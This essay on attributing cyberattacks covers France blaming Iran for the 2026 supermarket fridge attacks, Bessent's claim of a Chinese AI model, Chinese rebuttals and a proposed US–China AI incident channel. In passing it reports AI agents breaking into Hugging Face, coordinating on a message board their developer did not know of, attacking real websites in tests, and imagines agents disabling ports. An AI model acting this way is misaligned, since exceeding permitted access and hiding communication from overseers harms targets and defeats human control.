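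Each of the four clues is fairly weak. The scanning technique is to send requests in Modbus, a standard language for industrial equipment, to the port Modbus normally uses, and many other hackers do the same. Anyone can use FOFA, a Chinese search engine for internet-connected devices. A propaganda outlet may relay an attack that somebody else carried out, and a forger can leave a few words of Farsi. The servers are weaker evidence than they seem, because C4 connects them to the unit through the scanning technique and does not claim that the unit was already known to own them. The Iranian addresses are better evidence if the devices were not relays for someone elsewhere.

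The unit's history strengthens the case. C4 reports that Shahid Kaveh has had programs for controlling Schneider, Siemens and Rockwell equipment since at least June 2024. In March and April 2026 the unit claimed a sabotage campaign against Israeli and American interests that affected refrigeration equipment in Israel. Few other groups would have a reason to spoil food in France without asking for money. But the unit advertises its attacks, so an imitator would know what to copy.

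France is probably right about Iran, though the published evidence does not rule out an imitator and C4 does not say how confident it is. C4 has access to secret intelligence and may know more than the published evidence shows. Intelligence Online's *Comment Paris a attribué à Téhéran la cyberattaque sur ses supermarchés* (2026) reports that secret exchanges at the top of the French state contributed to the accusation.

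Iran's denial, like any denial, is worth very little as evidence. The foreign ministry called the accusation malicious and baseless, and accused France of trying to distract the public from its own destructive policies in the region (Xinhua's *L'Iran rejette les accusations françaises d'implication dans une cyberattaque* (2026)). ABC News' *What to know about 'unprecedented' cyberattacks on refrigerators in France* (2026) quotes a further jibe that the French government was "unable even to control refrigerator temperatures".

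#### The second wave

On 2 November, a week before the French report, refrigeration systems failed again, this time across Europe. *France blames Iran for fridge cyberattacks, says some caused fires* (Martin, 2026) reports that the failures affected businesses in at least 11 countries, including British meat suppliers. The attackers also hit three sites of France's national blood service, where staff had to move some blood to other cold stores.

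C4's report does not cover this second wave, so it can't be read as France blaming Iran for it. Nor does the use of the same method prove that the same people were responsible. By November, news reports across Europe had explained how the October attack worked, and anyone who had followed them could have tried the same thing. Many of the controllers were old models from the Danish manufacturer Danfoss that no longer received security updates, and their control pages were open to the internet.

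### Why governments accuse, and why they keep quiet

In a radio interview, French foreign minister Jean-Noël Barrot promised measures, including EU-wide entry bans and asset freezes, partly to deter anyone "in Iran or elsewhere" from repeating the attack, according to Xinhua's *Le MAE français menace de prendre des mesures contre l'Iran* (2026).

Shahid Kaveh's record gives little reason to think that naming attackers is enough to deter them. The US State Department had already offered up to $10 million for information on six officials connected to the group's 2023 attacks on American water utilities. In September 2026 it offered another reward, for information on a man it accused of overseeing the group's operations. The attack on France came the following month. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio, quoted in *France Blames Iran for Supermarket Fridge Hack* (Poireault, 2026), said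 attackers learn that they face almost no penalty when outrage leads to nothing. Naming may have discouraged other groups, but nobody can count the attacks they decided against.

A government may also make an accusation to win allies or to help one. After a cyberattack destroyed Albanian government data in July 2022, American specialists spent weeks in the country helping to investigate. When Albania blamed Iran that September, the White House backed it the same day in its *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on Iran's Cyberattack Against Albania* (2022). France also needs its allies because EU sanctions require the consent of all 27 members. A published report gives a hesitant member something to show its parliament.

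Domestic politics can push a government to make an accusation or to keep quiet. Voters who find empty freezers want to know whose fault it is, and blaming a hostile state is more comfortable than blaming years of neglected equipment, though both may be at fault. Richard Horne, who heads Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), complained after the second wave that too many organisations had been "doing tech on the cheap". In 2016, by contrast, President Obama's officials hesitated for weeks to accuse Russia of interfering in the presidential election, partly because they feared that voters would see the accusation as an attempt to help Hillary Clinton.

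Commercial rivalry is harder to prove as a motive, but American developers may gain customers when buyers believe that Chinese models are dangerous. When the US government accused Chinese companies of distillation in September, China's commerce ministry, which has its own country's companies to protect, replied that the United States was using its security agencies to protect a monopoly.

Governments that stay silent often want to protect a source, as in the Sony case. They may also be in the middle of a negotiation, have no response ready, or run similar operations themselves. Jalabert and colleagues describe how France kept quiet for years, even when the evidence pointed clearly to Moscow, until President Macron announced in May 2025 that it would attribute hostile acts systematically.

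Even after that promise, France chose when to make its accusations. C4's report of November 2026 also blames a second Iranian unit, Shahid Shoostari, for a 2023 attack on the satirical magazine *Charlie Hebdo* and for an attempt to hijack video screens during the 2024 Paris Olympics. Microsoft had publicly linked the *Charlie Hebdo* attack to the same group within about a month. The French government did so almost four years later, when the older cases helped to show a pattern. In December 2025, Germany accused Russia of a 2024 attack on air traffic control and a campaign against the February 2025 elections. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions, interpreted the accusations as probably a form of diplomatic pressure on Russia.

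The timing of an accusation is therefore poor evidence of whether it is true. A motive may explain why a government spoke in November and not in March, but the government could have the same motive for publishing a correct finding. Selective accusation distorts the overall record more, because governments rarely accuse their friends in public. Anyone who judges countries by how often they are officially accused will overestimate the share of attacks that come from the accusers' rivals. An investigator who based a prior for the port case on that record would start with too much suspicion of China.

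### "That was a Chinese model"

Bessent made his claim on 12 November at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, while arguing that Chinese models are dangerous. He mentioned refrigerators in 150 French grocery stores, said "That was a Chinese model," and called Iranians with a Chinese model "probably the worst of all worlds". International Business Times' *Bessent Warns Of Dangers Of Chinese AI* (2026) noted the next day that nobody had independently confirmed the claim.

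He did not name the model or say how he knew. The number of stores he gave was far below the French figure of about 700. This suggests he was not speaking from a detailed briefing, although officials often misremember figures.

The claim is plausible because the leading American vendors do not serve customers in Iran, while anyone can download a Chinese open-weight model. American intelligence may also have seen something it has not published. But the claim still needs evidence, such as the attackers' instructions to a model, an agent's working files like those found after the attack on Taiwan, or a Chinese vendor's records of the account.

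C4 had access to traces from the attackers' servers, but its report does not mention AI. This is slight evidence against Bessent's claim. It does not refute the claim, because the report is short and deals with who carried out the attack, so C4 could have left out a tool that did not help identify them. The only Chinese product in the report is FOFA, a search engine. Someone in Washington may have mistaken it for an AI model, but that is speculation.

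On 3 November, before Bessent spoke, officials at Britain's NCSC said that the refrigerator attacks probably would not have required advanced AI, because they exploited known weaknesses in old equipment (The Straits Times' *Supermarket fridge attack is just the start, says UK cybersecurity chief* (2026)). Chinese writers have since used this comment against Bessent. It does not contradict him, since people use AI models for many tasks they could do without one. If the officials are right, though, a Chinese model would have saved the attackers some time but made little difference to whether they could carry out the attacks.

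#### The Chinese replies

The state newspaper Global Times published the first detailed reply the day after Bessent's speech. In *US uses French supermarket cyberattacks to smear Chinese AI*, Yin (2026) quotes Hu Qimu, a Chinese professor, who correctly pointed out that Bessent had presented no public technical evidence. Hu also suggested that Washington could use the claim as a pretext for suppressing Chinese AI. But as the French case shows, an accuser's motive does not settle whether the accusation is true.

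Two weeks later, Hu Dingkun went further in Science and Technology Daily's *污蔑中国AI攻击欧洲制冷系统毫无根据* (2026). Hu read the French report and the warnings that American, German and Swedish agencies issued about the attacks, and found no mention of a Chinese model in any of them. This is the best argument on the Chinese side, and readers can check it.

His other arguments are weaker. He writes that Chinese developers take safety seriously. Moonshot, for example, removed data about hacking from the later stages of training for Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Tencent removed material on developing attacks from the training of Hy4. But Moonshot released its model on 24 October and Tencent on 4 November, so neither example is evidence about the models available to hackers on 11 October. He also lists failures of American models, including tests in which Google's Gemini 4 Argon attacked real websites. Those failures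 matter for AI safety, but they have no bearing on what happened in French supermarkets.

On 28 October, before anyone had mentioned a Chinese model, China's Ministry of State Security published an article about the attacks as a warning to Chinese companies. It included advice on passwords and on keeping industrial controllers off the internet.

### The operator and the model's country of origin

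Suppose that Bessent was right. The five questions inside "who did it?" show how little his claim would change.

| Question | France's answer | Bessent's answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which machines and accounts? | Servers that also scanned industrial equipment; addresses leading to Iran | None |
| Which model? | None | A Chinese one, unnamed |
| Who operated it? | Shahid Kaveh | "The Iranians" |
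| Who developed it? | None | A Chinese developer, unnamed |
| Did a state direct it? | Yes, Iran | Iran, by implication |

Shahid Kaveh belongs to the Revolutionary Guards, an organ of the Iranian state. If France is right that Shahid Kaveh was the operator, its conduct is legally Iran's, whatever software it ran. China would share legal responsibility only if it had knowingly helped, and Bessent did not allege that.

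He did allege that Chinese models lack "guardrails", which is a complaint about the developer and could be a fair one. A vendor deserves some blame if it ignores an account that is obviously attacking foreign infrastructure, and a developer deserves some if it publishes a model it knows to be unusually good at sabotage without taking any precautions. To judge either charge, we need to know which model was used, what it did in the attack, and whether other models would have refused. If the model isn't named, nobody can test it, and every Chinese developer falls under suspicion.

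If an attacker used an American model, American officials would hardly accept that this made the United States responsible. When the GTG-1002 group used Claude for espionage, nobody sensible concluded that the United States had attacked the targets.

If a country's companies keep releasing models that criminals and hostile states prefer, other governments may fairly ask that country to regulate those companies better. To show such a pattern, they would need figures from many incidents on how often attackers use Chinese models compared with American ones, but nobody has identified the model used in most of the attacks in the public tracker *AI Hacking Incidents*.

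In the port case, headlines would very probably call the incident "a Chinese AI attack" if the model match were confirmed. A careful government could prevent some of the damage by naming the operator and the model in separate sentences, with a confidence level for each, and by publicly saying when it has no evidence that the developer's government was involved.

### China's accusations against American agencies

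China also makes public accusations. In September 2022, its National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center and the security company Qihoo 360 blamed the US National Security Agency (NSA) for hacking Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which does military research. In April 2025, police in Harbin put three alleged NSA employees on a wanted list over cyberattacks on the Asian Winter Games. That October, the Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of hacking the centre that keeps China's official time.

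The evidence in the Xi'an case closely resembles the evidence in Western accusations. The investigators reported that almost all the activity took place during American office hours and that it stopped on American public holidays. They found signs of an American keyboard. They had also identified 41 hacking tools, 16 of which were identical to NSA tools that a group called the Shadow Brokers had leaked.

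These clues have the same weaknesses as their Western equivalents. A forger can work American hours. The Shadow Brokers began publishing the tools in 2016, and after that anyone could use them, so a match is strong evidence only for earlier intrusions.

Outside analysts have mostly been unimpressed by these accusations. Dakota Cary, a China specialist at the American security company SentinelOne, reviewed several years of them in 2024. He found that Chinese companies and agencies seldom published the technical data others would need to check their claims, and that many reports recycled leaked American documents. He also found that from 2023, China increasingly made its accusations through state media without any technical analysis. SentinelOne competes with Chinese security companies, but anyone can check his main point by looking for the data.

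The accusations could still be true despite the poor evidence. The NSA's job is to spy on foreign governments, and documents leaked by Edward Snowden show that it had broken into the networks of the Chinese company Huawei. Most experts would be surprised if it had not also spied on Chinese military research. The situation resembles the Sony case in December 2014, when the accuser was probably right but had published too little evidence to prove it.

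Both governments demand evidence from each other that they do not supply themselves. When the US Justice Department accused China of hacking in October 2026, the foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning objected to spreading false information for political purposes. American officials dismiss Chinese reports about the NSA in much the same way. Each side could improve its credibility without any agreement by publishing malware samples, network addresses and the times of the attacks for researchers in third countries to test.

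### What makes people believe an accusation

Survey experiments give a partial answer. Researchers write several versions of an invented cyberattack that differ in one or more details, randomly assign them to many people, and compare the responses. The random assignment lets researchers attribute differences in the responses to those details.

Eric Jardine, Nathaniel Porter and Ryan Shandler published an experiment on public support for retaliation in the *Journal of Peace Research* in 2024, with 2,025 American respondents. They varied how certain the attribution was and which country was suspected. Respondents were less willing to support retaliation when the attribution was less certain. This effect was large when the suspect was a friendly country and smaller when it was a rival. Party loyalties also made a difference.

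In another survey experiment, Kathryn Hedgecock and Lauren Sukin found that the certainty and timing of an attribution affected support for retaliation more than the amount of damage the attack had done. If a government takes months to find the culprit, the public may therefore have lost interest in a response by then.

Both experiments measured support for retaliation rather than belief in the accusation. Somebody can be convinced that Iran was responsible and still oppose sanctions. The attacks were also invented, whereas real accusations come with denials, party politics and weeks of news coverage. Neither experiment tested whether people distinguish between the attacker and the maker of the attacker's software.

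The finding about rivals still applies to Bessent's claim. Americans who already distrust both Iran and China would need very little evidence to believe that the two were involved together. A Chinese audience would believe an accusation against the NSA for the same reason, which is also why the two governments in the port calculation disagreed. Convincing a sceptical foreign audience therefore takes a much stronger public case than satisfying voters at home.

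### Accusing wrongly, late or never

A false accusation can come from an ordinary mistake. In November 2011, an intelligence centre run by the state of Illinois reported that hackers in Russia had destroyed a pump at a small water utility. The logs showed a login from Russia, but a contractor had made it months earlier, when the utility asked for his help while he was on holiday there. Nobody had phoned him, although his username was in the log next to the Russian address. The FBI found no evidence of an intrusion.

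That story embarrassed some officials and did little lasting harm. In a crisis between armed rivals, the same mistake could lead to sanctions or worse while the real cause went unrepaired. AI agents increase this risk. If OpenAI's test agents had broken into a Chinese ministry instead of Hugging Face, Chinese investigators would have had good reason to suspect the NSA.

A late accusation is more likely to be right, but it has less effect. In April 2015, hackers posing as supporters of the Islamic State group took the French television channel TV5Monde off the air. Within two months, the French press was reporting that investigators suspected Russians. The government did not officially blame Russian military intelligence until April 2025, in the French Foreign Ministry's *Attribution of cyber attacks on France to the Russian military intelligence service* (2025), so the hackers' false claim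 went without official correction for ten years.

Silence also has drawbacks that are easy to overlook. The attacker faces no consequences, other potential victims may not learn whom to watch for, and states lose the chance to declare that such attacks are unacceptable. Someone else may also offer an explanation first. The French report did not address what software the attackers had used or who was behind the second wave, and Bessent could give his own account of the software before anyone had published a better one.

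Governments can reduce these dangers by issuing warnings separately from accusations. A warning can identify the equipment other companies should disconnect without naming a culprit. Several national agencies, even China's security ministry, published such advice about the refrigeration controllers. If agents had disabled three countries' ports, the governments there could publish the technical traces within a day and ask companies everywhere to preserve their logs. They could name the operator weeks later, once they had enough evidence.

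A government can wait only so long, because once journalists have the story, keeping quiet may make it look incompetent or complicit, and officials will start to brief reporters anonymously. A short public statement of what investigators know, what they don't know and when they expect to report would probably give the government more time than silence would.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

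A government can ask about an incident privately before publicly accusing anyone. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed on a channel for AI incidents, and they discussed it again in November. They have not yet decided which incidents it covers, who staffs it, or whether the side that receives a message has to answer.

Public statements from the same months show how much the two governments using the channel distrust each other. On 9 September, China's commerce ministry offered "constructive and professional" discussion, noting that the two presidents had agreed to hold government talks on AI, but it also threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies over distillation. A month later, Mao Ning described cybersecurity as a common concern of both countries and urged Washington to deal with it through dialogue as equals. The American statements were the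 distillation accusations and Bessent's claim.

#### What the two governments still have to define

The threshold matters because both governments complain about ordinary hacking all the time. If the channel covered every intrusion in which someone used a model, each side would soon ignore the other's messages, but if it covered only catastrophes, warnings would come too late to help. The escalation criteria of Gomez and colleagues could provide a middle course because they include a developer's loss of control over an agent, the kind of incident in which early notice is most useful.

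The channel's staff need both technical knowledge and authority. A diplomat can forward a message but may not know whether a fragment of a log is meaningful, and an engineer can't order a company to shut down its agents. Governments also know only what developers tell them. OpenAI's own incident-response leaders did not know about the agents' message board in June 2026, so an American official on the channel that month could have given an honest but wrong answer to a Chinese question.

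The channel between the two governments could fail when they need it most unless each has a duty to answer. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the American defence secretary asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart, and Beijing declined. A duty to answer in full would be unrealistic, because a full answer about an AI incident might take days or touch on military secrets. The two governments could more easily promise to acknowledge a message within a few hours, to have the relevant logs preserved, and to report within a set time whether anyone had searched them.

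#### Whether a private warning can delay an accusation

The American warnings to Russia in 2016 are the most instructive precedent. The CIA's director warned the head of Russia's security service about election interference on 4 August, and President Obama raised it with President Putin in early September. The public accusation followed on 7 October. On 31 October, Washington sent a further message over a line the two countries had set up for cyber incidents. The private warnings therefore began about two months before the accusation, but Obama's officials had domestic reasons to delay accusing Russia publicly, and Russia gave them nothing in return that would have justified waiting longer.

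A warning is more likely to delay an accusation if the accused government has something useful to offer. Suppose American test agents had disabled the ports and China was one of the victims. If Washington reported within a day that the agents were American and that the developer was shutting them down, and explained how to remove them, Beijing would still be angry, but it would have little reason to accuse the US military of an attack. A government that admits an accident early also makes its later denials more believable.

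The channel would be much less useful after a deliberate attack. The guilty government would deny everything, and a detailed question might show it which of its servers the investigators had found. It could then delete records and avoid the same mistakes next time. Investigating governments would therefore hold back their best evidence, and an innocent government might receive too little to help clear itself. To get around this, investigators could first ask the suspected government to preserve a broad set of logs, without revealing which entry matters.

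The channel also doesn't stop other people from making public accusations. Its operators could be exchanging logs while a cabinet minister tells an audience that a Chinese model was to blame. The two governments could agree not to publicly name each other in an open case for, say, 72 hours after the first message, but this would bind only the officials who choose to respect it. Countries outside the arrangement could still accuse anyone at any time, and they might include the victims, as they would if the ports belonged to Brazil, Kenya and Greece.

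Three days would still give vendors time to preserve their logs, a developer time to search its own tests, and both governments time to find out whether they were dealing with an attack or an accident. France took four weeks to accuse Iran, so a government that waits three days for an answer from Beijing or Washington loses very little.
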